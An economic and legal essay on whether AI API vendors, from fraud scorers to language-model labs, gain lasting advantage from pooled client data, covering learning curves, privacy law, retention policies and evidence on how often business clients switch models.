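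A vendor that follows Tunguz's advice puts this trust at risk. Suppose a recommendation vendor makes $60,000 of profit a year from each of 50 clothing shops, then launches a shopping app. Each new user brings in $50 and costs $40 in advertising, leaving $10. If 20 shops leave because the vendor now competes with them, it loses $1.2 million of profit a year and needs 120,000 new app users every year to replace it.

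The vendor might not even earn the $10. In large field experiments at Meta, described by Aridor and colleagues, Wernerfelt and colleagues found that removing data from outside Meta raised the median cost of winning an additional customer by 37%. With that increase, each new user would cost the vendor about $55, for a loss of nearly $5. A fraud vendor may not attract users at all, since it is hard to imagine why anyone would open a fraud-scoring app. The advice to own the end user makes more sense for large AI labs, which already have popular consumer products. Even so, a personal agent that shops for its users could alarm retailers that buy the same lab's models.

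But neutrality doesn't distinguish a vendor from other neutral vendors, and clients will often give it up for better results. Advertisers spend heavily with Google, Meta and Amazon despite the obvious conflicts of interest. The Trade Desk, which makes independence central to its pitch, is shrinking, while AppLovin, which both runs the auction and bids in it, is growing quickly. A game developer may dislike that arrangement, but it could afford to leave only if another buyer paid as much for its ad space.

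## How much does more client data improve the product?

Pooled data protects a vendor only if more of it makes the predictions noticeably better, and only if clients care about the difference. A learning curve helps with the first of these. It plots a model's error against the number of examples in its training data, and for many tasks it roughly follows a power law:

error = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of examples, a depends on the task and the model, and b determines how quickly the error falls. If b is 0.3, ten times as much data almost exactly halves the error (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50). Doubling the data cuts the error by only 19%.

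The table applies this curve to a fraud-detection vendor that makes the wrong decision on 2% of orders after learning from a million of them. The client is a merchant with five million $200 orders a year, and each mistake costs it $80.

| Orders in the training data | Error | Mistakes a year | Cost to the merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 100,000 | $8 million |
| 10 million | 1% | 50,000 | $4 million |
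| 100 million | 0.5% | 25,000 | $2 million |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | 12,500 | $1 million |

At a fee of 0.25%, this merchant would pay its vendor $2.5 million a year. Going from 2% to 1% saves the merchant $4 million, so it should choose the better vendor at full price even if the worse one is free. The last step in the table saves only $1 million and requires another 900 million orders.

The same improvement can also be worth very little. If a second-hand marketplace uses image labels to suggest categories for five million photographs a year, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% again removes 50,000 mistakes. But sellers can correct a wrong category with one tap. If each mistake costs the marketplace a cent, the better model saves it $500 a year, which is too little to justify a procurement meeting.

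Some errors remain however much data a vendor has. If 0.8 points of the 2% error come from causes such as wrongly labeled orders, ten times the data halves only the other 1.2 points, so the error falls to 1.4% instead of 1%.

### How steep real learning curves are

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves for several tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models on random samples of the same dataset, roughly doubling the sample size each time, and recorded the best model's error at each size.

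| Task | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | Over 35,000 times as much |

The measure of error differs between tasks, so only the rough pattern matters. An exponent of 0.3 is realistic for images and speech but far too high for language. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image models did no better than guessing, which resembles the flat start of Hagiu and Wright's S-shaped curve. Better model designs lowered the whole error curve but didn't make it steeper.

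These experiments are old, and none of them involved fraud or advertising. They also drew all their examples from the same source, whereas a vendor's next client sells different goods to different people. That client's data might improve the product for existing clients much less than these experiments suggest, or more if it fills a gap. The studies of working businesses are more useful here because they separate different ways of having "more data".

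### More customers or longer histories

Amazon has data on a huge number of products, and has sold many of them for years. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used its sales records to test whether demand forecasts improve with the number of products, N, or with the number of periods for which a product has been on sale, T. Theory suggests that the error should shrink in proportion to

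1/√N + 1/√T

They found that forecasts improved with longer histories, but that adding products made essentially no difference.

A startup can still gain from data on more products. With 10,000 products and 100 weeks of sales, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.1. Doubling the number of products reduces the total by 3%, while doubling the history reduces it by 27%. With only ten products and the same history, doubling the products helps about three times as much as doubling the history. Amazon may already have so many products that adding more no longer helps. Bajari and colleagues also acknowledged that their estimate for longer histories may not be a causal effect. Products that stay on sale for years could be easier to forecast for other reasons.

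An experiment on a German news site with over 20 million monthly visitors avoids that problem because it assigned readers at random (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021, *The Editor and the Algorithm*). From December 2017 to May 2018, each visit to the homepage showed either the editor's choice of articles or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article. The algorithm based its choice on what everyone was reading and what that reader had clicked before.

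Clicks on the fourth article rose by about 4% on average, after allowing for differences between readers. But the average hides a good deal. For readers with up to three earlier visits, the editor did better than the algorithm. After about five visits the algorithm pulled ahead, and at 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks. Beyond that the gain barely grew. More readers on the previous day helped only those whose tastes were close to the average, and did essentially nothing for people with unusual interests. (The number of readers also rises with big news stories, so this finding is weaker than the one about personal histories.)

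The valuable data was each reader's own history on that site, which weakens the case that a recommendation vendor would benefit from pooling data across clients. Sen told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that data can give a news organization some advantage, but it doesn't seem to be "a runaway hit".

The financial gain was also modest. Claussen and colleagues estimate that extending the 4% gain to the whole site would bring in about $18,000 a month in advertising, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist to run the system. A vendor's fee would have to come out of that revenue, and the client could run the system itself with one employee. The estimate is based on a single site and an algorithm that Google published in 2010, so a current system might earn more.

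### Rare requests

A large pool of data should help most with rare requests, and web search has many of those. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

For a year, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. They counted only the changes in clicks that they could attribute to Bing changing its top result, because people who search for a news event early may click more than those who search later, whatever Bing shows them.

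The click rate rose roughly logarithmically with the number of searches, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches added 1.5 points. Google has about eight times Bing's share of the US desktop market, yet access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the paper's simulation, giving Bing this access didn't noticeably change either company's market share.

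Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It depends on strong assumptions and extends results for new search terms to popular ones. But earlier research on search engines found gains of a similar size. If eight times the market share adds about one percentage point of clicks, a few more clients are unlikely to give a startup a lead that competitors can't close.

### More variables

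New kinds of data can be worth much more than additional records of the same kind. *Returns to Data*, by Ullrich, Hannane and colleagues, studied companies that track people's web browsing to predict what kind of consumers they are. Adding users or websites brought diminishing returns, but combining the browsing data with demographic data improved the predictions considerably. Google, Facebook and Amazon can combine the two at scale, but a startup that sees only its clients' page views can't.

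The benefit also depends on which variable a company adds. According to *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, a user identifier is the most valuable variable for websites that sell ads, while browsing history adds only a little. An identifier links a visit to other records of the same person, as when a fraud vendor recognizes the same phone at several shops.

The best estimate of what outside data is worth comes from a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) estimated that if Meta could no longer use data from other companies' sites and apps to decide who sees an ad, the median cost of winning an additional customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. Small advertisers would lose the most. Aridor and colleagues quoted a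 somewhat larger increase, 37%, from this research.

More of Meta's own data evidently wasn't a good substitute for offsite tracking data. The published version, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2025), shows that one of the researchers worked at Meta, which had an interest in finding that tracking is valuable. The study's design is strong enough that this probably matters little for the direction of the result.

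### How quickly data goes out of date

At the start of January 2018, a programmer's mistake left the German news site's algorithm without new personal data for six days. Its gain over the editor turned into an 11% loss, which grew each day. The loss was smaller for readers with long histories, so old data retained some value, but it couldn't replace a few days of recent clicks.

Text data becomes outdated far more slowly. For *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on Reddit posts from different periods and tested how well they predicted recent posts. They found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text was about as useful as 50 megabytes of current text.

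Valavi and colleagues also prove that an unlimited supply of old data can be worth less than a limited amount of new data. For example, if fraudsters changed their methods so much that a perfect model of last year's fraud would misjudge 1.5% of this year's orders, a vendor with only last year's data couldn't get its error below 1.5%, however many orders it had. On the learning curve above, an entrant with ten million current orders has an error of 1%. Adding old data to current data can even make a model worse.

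How much this helps an entrant depends on how many orders it receives. The table compares an incumbent that has collected data at a steady rate for ten years with an entrant that has collected it at the same rate for one year. It assumes that data loses half its value over a fixed period and that b is 0.3.

| Time for data to lose half its value | Entrant's useful data, compared with the incumbent's | Entrant's extra error |
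|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 2% |
| 1 year | 50% | 23% |
| 7 years | 15% | 77% |
| Never | 10% | 100% |

When data ages quickly, a nine-year head start gives the incumbent almost no advantage after the entrant's first year, provided the entrant receives as many orders as the incumbent. If it receives only a tenth as many, its error stays about twice as high for as long as that difference lasts. Rapid change therefore removes the advantage of old data, but the incumbent still benefits from having many current clients for as long as it can keep them.

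A fixed half-life is a simplification, because Valavi and colleagues show that the loss of value also depends on the size of the dataset. There doesn't seem to be a comparable public measurement for fraud or ad models, so it's hard to say which row of the table a real fraud vendor belongs in. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) shows in theory that data stays useful longer when the task changes slowly, but how much longer has to be measured.

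### When a general model improves

Improvements in general models can also make an archive less important in slow-changing tasks. For example, a specialist that detects banned goods in photographs might have ten million labeled examples and an error rate of 1%, while a general model following a written policy has an error rate of 2% without any of those examples. If the specialist needs ten times as much data to halve its error, it will need 100 million examples to restore its lead once the next general model reaches 1%. It will need another tenfold increase each time the general model halves its error again, and no client base grows that fast for long.

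The specialist can start from the better general model and train it further on its own examples. It is uncertain whether the pattern Hestness and colleagues found also holds for this kind of training, but if it does, a vendor with ten times a rival's data would still make half as many mistakes. But if both vendors' error rates fell by nine tenths, from 2% and 1% to 0.2% and 0.1%, choosing the better one would save the merchant in the first table $400,000 a year instead of $4 million. At that difference, the merchant would choose the worse vendor if it were free.

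Specialized models like Jev can still be cheaper than general models, which matters to a client with a billion easy decisions to make. But this advantage comes from engineering, and a rival can train another small model, perhaps using a general model to label the examples.

### What startups and their investors believe

AI startups think data matters. In earlier rounds of the survey that Impink and colleagues report, 83% of respondents trained their models on customers' data, and about 37% called training data the most important factor in their success.

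Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, tested whether startups with proprietary data later raised more venture capital. They contacted 2,517 startups, and 325 replied. They matched those with and without such data by age, size and region, which left 150 to compare. Startups that used data they had collected themselves raised significantly more between January 2019 and May 2020, after controlling for earlier funding, age and whether they were near San Francisco.

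The main estimate is a difference of 2.7 in the logarithm of funding. Taken literally, that means about 14 times as much money, which isn't believable. Many of the startups raised nothing in the period, so the figure probably reflects mostly whether a startup raised anything. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, startups with proprietary data were 23 percentage points more likely to see their funding grow faster than before.

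The link with funding was strongest for startups that used only their own data, at 4.8. It was much weaker, at 1.9, for those that combined their own data with customers' data, which API vendors mostly depend on. There was no significant link among startups that said owning data wasn't a major advantage in their market.

Even the stronger result reflects what investors believed. A venture capitalist who thinks data protects a startup from competitors will pay more for a startup that has some, whether or not the theory is right. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded startups may also find it easier to get data, or that good founders may be better at getting both funding and data. To show a lasting advantage, a study would have to follow margins and client losses for years after rivals arrived. This one ends in May 2020, well before every rival could start from a strong general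 language model.

Jang and Jang (2026), in *How Does AI Data Shape the Competitive Advantage of Artificial Intelligence Startups?*, use case studies and cluster analysis, which groups companies with similar characteristics, to identify four types of AI startup, oriented toward clients, quality, algorithms or growth. Their main finding is that the effect of data on defensibility depends on how specific its audience is. That is plausible and fits the news experiment, where other people's clicks helped only readers with similar tastes. But their extended abstract gives no sample size or results for each group, and sorting startups into types doesn't show which ones keep their profits.

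### Which tasks reward more data

The case for continued returns from more client data is strongest in fraud scoring, because fraudsters adapt and an improvement of one percentage point can be worth millions. A vendor with many current clients should stay ahead of one with few. In ad targeting, too, recent outcomes matter more than a large archive, but the vendor needs continued access to them.

Recommendations also need fresh data, since tastes and catalogs change, but here most of the useful data comes from the client's own visitors, and any vendor the client connects will receive it. Demand forecasts are similar, because a product's sales history belongs to the shop that sold it. In both cases, more data improves the product but gives the vendor little protection from rivals.

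Ordinary image labeling and speech recognition change slowly enough for a general model to catch up, and for many clients it already has. Moderation is a partial exception, because people who sell banned goods change their photographs to avoid detection. For drafting and summarizing, more data improves general quality so little that one vendor's client data would hardly affect it. These tasks often depend on recent facts, such as this week's prices or a new court ruling, but the client can include those in a request to any vendor's model.

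## May the vendor learn from its clients' data?

A fraud vendor that scores a boot shop's orders doesn't automatically have the right to train a model on them, even though they are on its servers. That depends on its contract with the shop, privacy law, and what the shop has told its own customers, so even a vendor that processes billions of requests a year may not be allowed to train on any of them.

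Privacy law covers only data about people. When a client sends source code or an unreleased price list, the limits come mainly from the contract and trade-secret law.

### Working for the client or for itself

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data only on the controller's instructions. When the boot shop sends an order for scoring, the shop is normally the controller and the vendor is the processor. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes Anthropic's commercial customers as controllers and Anthropic as their processor.

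If the vendor then uses the shop's orders to improve a model that it sells to everyone, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. It therefore needs its own legal basis, such as the shoppers' consent or a "legitimate interest" that their interests don't override. Shoppers also have to be able to find out about this use, so in practice the shop has to mention it in its privacy notice. The shop's agreement isn't enough, because the shop can't waive its customers' rights.

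California is more permissive. A "service provider", roughly the equivalent of a processor, may use personal information internally to improve the service it provides to the client, even if the contract doesn't mention this, but it can't use the information to perform services for someone else. In an example from the state's regulations, an email-marketing company may study how people respond to one client's emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but it can't use that client's mailing list to send another client's emails.

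A vendor could reasonably read this as permission to train a shared fraud model, since other clients would get a better model but not the records. Telling an electronics shop that a particular phone was used to buy boots yesterday looks more like reusing the mailing list, though the regulations separately allow some uses of data to fight fraud. A client's contract can still forbid uses that California allows.

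### What the language-model vendors promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on paying clients' API data by default, but their consumer products generally train on conversations unless the user opts out. The table is based on OpenAI's developer pages, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. For the Gemini app, it uses a Google help page and the privacy notice that ConductAtlas quotes.

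| Product | Does the vendor train on the data? | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the client opts in | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | March 2026 |
| Claude API | Only if the client opts in or sends feedback | Undated |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user declines | August 2025 |
| Gemini API, paid | No | 2025 |
| Gemini app | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | May 2026 |

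Anthropic presents its consumer policy as a choice, since new users select a preference when they sign up. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the policy as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

Storage periods differ too. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and otherwise normally deletes them within 30 days. Withdrawing permission later does not change models already trained on the chats, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google deletes consumer Gemini activity after 18 months by default (Google's *Gemini*), but as of March 2025 it kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years.

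These companies can therefore use the public's conversations to improve the models they sell to clients that share no data. A startup that sells only an API has no such conversations to learn from.

### Zero data retention

Some clients won't accept even 30 days of storage. Under zero data retention, the vendor processes each request and returns the answer without storing either. It still knows how many tokens to bill for, but it can't review the answers later to find the bad ones or use the data for training.

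This would be especially damaging in fraud scoring, because a chargeback can arrive 90 days after the purchase, when the vendor would no longer have the order it belongs to. Even a 30-day limit would make many of these labels unusable unless the client sent the order again along with the outcome.

Vendors that offer zero retention may still keep some data. OpenAI has to approve each client for zero retention, and even then, features such as fine-tuning and stored files keep data. OpenAI also retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

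In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for clients with zero-retention agreements (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). It wanted to detect misuse visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Many clients, especially in regulated industries, still found the policy hard to accept.

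In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed automated checks that show the company's staff only the type and severity of a problem, not the content. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a system that can keep the logs in the customer's own cloud account, and offered eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. Stripe is among the companies that plan to keep their Claude logs to themselves, although it pools its own merchants' payment data to detect fraud.

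This dispute concerned only a month of data storage for safety purposes. If Anthropic had to make concessions on that, a startup with much less bargaining power will probably struggle to get large clients to let it train on their data.

A startup that sells through an intermediary may not receive its clients' data. According to AWS's documentation, some models on Amazon Bedrock require clients to allow data sharing with the model's provider, but in other modes the provider receives none. Vercel's *TypeSafe AI's Jev now available on AI Gateway* shows developers how to request zero retention from Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, with one setting in their code.

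### Why fraud clients agree to share

Fraud vendors can ask for more freedom to use their clients' data because the pooled data is part of what they sell. If a shop wants to know whether a phone has been used to order from other shops, those shops have to share their orders, and they will expect the same in return.

Each shop would still prefer to get the scores without contributing. In a pool of 1,000 similar shops, one shop's orders make up 0.1% of the data, so withholding them would barely affect its own scores. If every shop withheld its orders, there would be no pool. A fraud vendor can prevent this by making sharing a condition of the service. A language-model vendor would find this much harder, because its model already works without the client's prompts and its competitors don't ask for them.

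The law also favors fraud prevention, which the GDPR's preamble names as a legitimate interest. Stripe's data-processing terms describe Stripe as a controller when it monitors payments for fraud. This doesn't let a vendor reuse the same order data for advertising, since a shopper who expects a fraud check may not expect a profile of their shopping preferences.

### What happens to a vendor that breaks its promises

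Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned "model-as-a-service" companies about their use of client data in a blog post, which Inside Global Tech (2024) dates to January 9, 2024. They wrote that a vendor could be liable if it promised not to train on customers' data and then did so, even through a workaround, or if it hid facts that would affect a client's decision to buy. They added that a vendor could infer a client's size and growth from its API usage, and that taking competitively valuable information from clients might also be unfair competition.

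A month later, the agency warned companies not to rewrite their privacy terms after collecting the data, as Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reports. A vendor with five years of client data that it promised not to use can't safely start using that data by changing its terms of service.

The January post was nonbinding guidance. The FTC removed around 300 posts in March 2025, after its leadership changed, according to TechCrunch's *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, but this one was apparently still online in July 2026. It relies on the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which is still law. The agency has become less willing to act against AI products just because someone could misuse them, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks it may still favor cases about deception. Secretly training on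 clients' data after promising not to would be a fairly clear example of deception. The unfair-competition theory seems less certain to survive.

The penalty can include having to delete the model. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had also used this work to build face recognition for business customers. The FTC says such orders can cover models developed "in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained data.

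Suppose 20 of a fraud vendor's 1,000 clients never agreed to let it train on their data, and their orders make up 2% of the pool. Removing those orders would raise the error by only about 0.6% on the learning curve used earlier, with b at 0.3. But the vendor might have to withdraw the whole model until it had trained a replacement, and it could train one quickly only if it had recorded which client each order came from.

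Credit-reporting law adds duties when a score affects a consumer's access to credit, insurance, a job or the like. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that regularly assembles information about consumers to supply reports for these decisions must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and investigate disputes. The law exempts a company's report about its own dealings with a customer, so pooling several clients' data can help bring a vendor under the law. Certegy and TeleCheck, which advised shops on whether to accept a customer's check, each paid $3.5 million to settle FTC charges under the act, in 2013 and 2014 respectively.

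A score that only helps a shop decide whether to ship an order is less clearly covered, and vendors can forbid clients to use it for lending or hiring. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit-scoring company can itself be making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score, so a vendor can't always leave responsibility for the outcome to its client.

### Learning without pooling the raw data

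A vendor could keep only aggregated statistics. For example, it might record that 900 of 100,000 orders from new accounts to parcel forwarders were fraudulent, then delete the orders. This preserves a useful pattern, but the vendor can no longer recognize a phone used in an earlier order or test a signal it didn't count before deleting the data. A statistic about a very small group, such as two shoppers in one village, may still identify them.

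With federated learning, the raw orders stay with the clients. The vendor sends each client the current model, the client trains it on its own orders, and only the changed parameters go back. The vendor then averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data:

new parameter = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of orders a client trained on and w is the value it sent back. If the boot shop has 20,000 orders and sends back 1.5, and the electronics shop has 80,000 and sends back 1.1, the new value is 1.18. The vendor repeats this until the model stops improving.

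Having clients train the model on their own data can teach it that certain combinations are risky, but it doesn't tell one shop that a phone was at another shop on Tuesday. Clients also need staff and computing power for the training, which many buy an API to avoid. The trained parameters can reveal something about the orders behind them, so the vendor may have to add random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Moving the training doesn't settle the legal question, since the vendor is still using the shop's data for its own purpose.

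Vendors can also offer free usage in exchange for permission. OpenAI gives eligible organizations up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on smaller ones if they share that traffic (OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*). At OpenRouter's average price for closed models, this would be worth roughly $2,100 a year. That might tempt a two-person company but not a bank, and enterprise and zero-retention accounts can't share this traffic. The client must also confirm that it has permission to share the data. OpenAI therefore probably learns more about small developers' work than about banks'.

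Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a narrower arrangement, in which organizations share their sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic can keep the sessions for up to two years, even if an organization leaves the program. Coding sessions are unusually useful because they often show whether the code worked.

Synthetic data seems less promising as a way around the rules. A vendor that trains a generator on clients' orders has still used those orders, and a generator trained without them won't produce examples of this week's new type of fraud. Generators also tend to reproduce common cases better than rare ones, and one that copies a rare case too closely may reveal a real person's details.

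Legally, the simplest solution is to train a separate model for each client. OpenAI uses the data that clients upload for fine-tuning only to customize their own version of the model, not for general training, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*. But a separate model learns only from its own client's data, and the boot shop has just 60 frauds a year.

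### Do privacy rules protect incumbents?

*Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) argues that privacy rules can strengthen the company with more data. Rules that slow learning do the most harm to the company that is behind, since it needs new customers' data to catch up. In the extreme case, the rules do no harm to an incumbent that has nothing left to learn but may keep its rival from ever getting started.

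A rule that stopped all vendors from collecting new client data would favor incumbents only while their old data stayed useful. If data lost half its value every seven years, an incumbent's data would keep 91% of its value after a year. If the half-life were three months, it would keep 6%. Fraud data ages quickly, so a fraud vendor has to keep collecting, and a rule that stopped new data pools from forming would soon make the old ones much less useful too. An incumbent gains more from a rule that lets existing arrangements continue, such as data-sharing clauses its clients have already accepted, but makes new ones harder to set up.

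With language-model APIs, the main obstacle is probably clients' desire for confidentiality, which would remain even if privacy laws such as the GDPR were repealed. Clients want to protect their code, contracts and plans whether or not these contain personal data, and vendors compete to reassure them.

Privacy rules can also hurt a small vendor before it has any data to learn from. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that in the week after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, which raised market concentration by 17%. Most of this faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Anthropic's enterprise customers now say that when they add a company that holds their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. That gives them a good reason to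 stay with the vendors they already have.

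## Do business clients switch vendors?

Business clients often change models, but usually to a newer one from the same vendor. Moves between vendors are harder to find, even on a gateway where switching can take one line of code. Rivals seem to gain market share mainly by winning new work, which matters a lot in such a fast-growing market. Nearly all of this evidence concerns language models, because comparable public records don't seem to exist for APIs that score fraud or label images.

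### Two records of what clients use

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines two sets of usage data. The first, collected from the website of the gateway OpenRouter, shows how many tokens each model processed each day, what each host charged, and roughly what people used the models for. The usage analysis covers 2025, when OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens. Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, according to DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* (2026).

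The other data comes from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which handled about that many tokens in the second quarter of 2025 alone. The Azure data shows which models each firm used each day from July 2023 to June 2025. The Azure findings below come from the 2025 paper, because an updated article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, uses only OpenRouter data.

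Neither group of clients is typical. People choose OpenRouter because it makes models easy to swap, and many of its clients are young companies that build apps. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens on OpenRouter and roleplay for about 15%. These clients should be much quicker to switch than a bank. Azure's clients are probably larger and more established, but OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure in this period. If a firm replaced OpenAI's model with Claude on Amazon's cloud, the Azure data would show only that it had stopped using Azure's models.

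OpenRouter can also lose the clients that are most loyal to one model vendor. It charges a 5.5% fee when clients buy credits, so a company that has settled on Claude and spends $1 million a year could save about $55,000 by buying directly from Anthropic. That move would look like a lost Anthropic client in OpenRouter's figures.

### Turnover among models and among vendors

Individual models don't stay popular for long. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60% of its tokens. They processed about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led the benchmarks for about a year.

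Vendors' shares of tokens moved a lot. Anthropic reached about 50% in early 2025, then lost the lead to Google, which had just over 40% by the middle of the year. The Chinese lab DeepSeek peaked at 20%. In late August, Elon Musk's xAI took a large share within a week of launching Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model.

But a vendor can lose half its share without losing any clients. Suppose a vendor supplies 50 billion of the 100 billion tokens that clients use each week. If total use doubles and all the new work goes to rivals, the vendor's share falls to 25%, though it sells as much as before. Market share is therefore a much better measure of who is winning new work than of who is losing old work.

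Counting model changes can also exaggerate how often clients change vendors. In programming, the most popular model went from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 within a few months, each time soon after the new one came out. Anthropic made all three. A coding company that made both changes would have tested its prompts twice but kept paying Anthropic under the same contract.

Clients in some fields don't upgrade. In marketing and trivia, the most popular model in late 2025 was an older version of Google's Gemini, even though a newer one was available. Most work on OpenRouter doesn't use the best models either. At the end of the year, the highest benchmark score was above 0.7, but only about a tenth of tokens went to models that scored above 0.6.

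This should encourage a vendor whose model is good enough for a simple task, but such tasks often pay badly. OpenRouter's clients paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimization. Despite its low price, translation was also the use most concentrated among a few vendors. Its concentration index was close to 8,000, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. Two vendors with 89% and 11% of the work would produce roughly that score.

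### What happens when a new model comes out

If clients readily switched vendors, a good new model should quickly reduce the use of competing models. Demirer and colleagues tested this by tracking the most popular models for 20 days before and after several launches. On Azure, they measured the share of firms using each model instead of the number of tokens.

| New model | Where | What happened to other leading models |
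|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Azure | The share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | OpenRouter | No clear losses, and total use grew |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | OpenRouter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much use as the new model gained, and rivals lost little |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | OpenRouter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much use as the new model gained, but many clients kept using it |
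| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | OpenRouter | DeepSeek Chat V3 and Claude 3.7 stopped growing, with no sudden drop |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | OpenRouter | No change in rivals' trends |

The two Azure models that firms left for GPT-4o were almost certainly OpenAI's own, given what Azure sold at the time. So the clearest moves in the table are upgrades from one OpenAI model to another. Grok succeeded partly because some coding apps offered it free.

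But the method probably misses many moves between vendors. A company that already has a contract and security approval can upgrade from one Claude model to the next as soon as it finishes testing, while bringing in another vendor can take months. If a company started looking for a replacement on the day Gemini 2.5 Pro came out and signed a contract six months later, a 20-day window would miss the switch. The comparison also assumes that nothing else happened at the same time, such as a large developer joining OpenRouter that week.

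A vendor can also be hurt by a rival without losing existing work. Suppose a model's use has been growing by 5% a week, then stops growing when a rival arrives. After ten weeks, its use is about 39% lower than it would have been, even if no client has cut back. The flattening after Gemini 2.5 Pro's launch may have been this kind of loss, but the data aren't enough to tell whether the growth would have continued.

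An earlier version of the research, by Fradkin (2025), found that use of a new model rises quickly and then levels off within weeks. This is consistent with the rest of the evidence if clients who like trying new models do so immediately, while the others wait until they have a reason to switch.

MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop where Fradkin presented the findings, calls it surprising that older models keep many users even though OpenRouter makes switching easy. It suggests that testing a new model may cost more than it seems, that companies may have built their software around the old one, or that the old model may be better at certain things.

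If clients stay because testing a new model is expensive, even a vendor with an ordinary model has some protection, at least until coding agents make the tests cheaper. But if they stay because the old model is better for their work, the vendor has to keep it better. On OpenRouter, switching models takes almost no new code, so clients who stay with a model must have another reason, such as testing, habit or a real difference in quality.

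### Why so many clients pass up a 90% discount

Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, allowing for their scores, how much text they could take in at once, and whether they could reason step by step. In one version of the calculation, being open changed the logarithm of the price by −2.00, which means that an open model cost

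e^(−2.00) ≈ 0.14

times as much as a comparable closed one, a discount of about 86%. Depending on which other differences they allowed for, the discount ranged from 85% to 91%. The 2026 article puts it at about 90%.

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on a closed model, and an open one with the same benchmark score would cost $10,000. If the company knows this and stays, it must think the closed model's better quality and the cost of switching are together worth at least $90,000 in the first year. For a company that spends $2,000 a year, the same discount saves only $1,800, which is less than the cost of a few days of an engineer's time. A large percentage discount therefore doesn't give every client a good reason to switch.

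The 2025 paper gives conflicting evidence on how many clients take the discount. Its chart shows open models' share of tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. The introduction puts the share "consistently below 30%", but the chart is more reliable. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi repeats the lower figure and reports that OpenRouter itself called a share of about 30% an "equilibrium", though the share in the chart was not stable.

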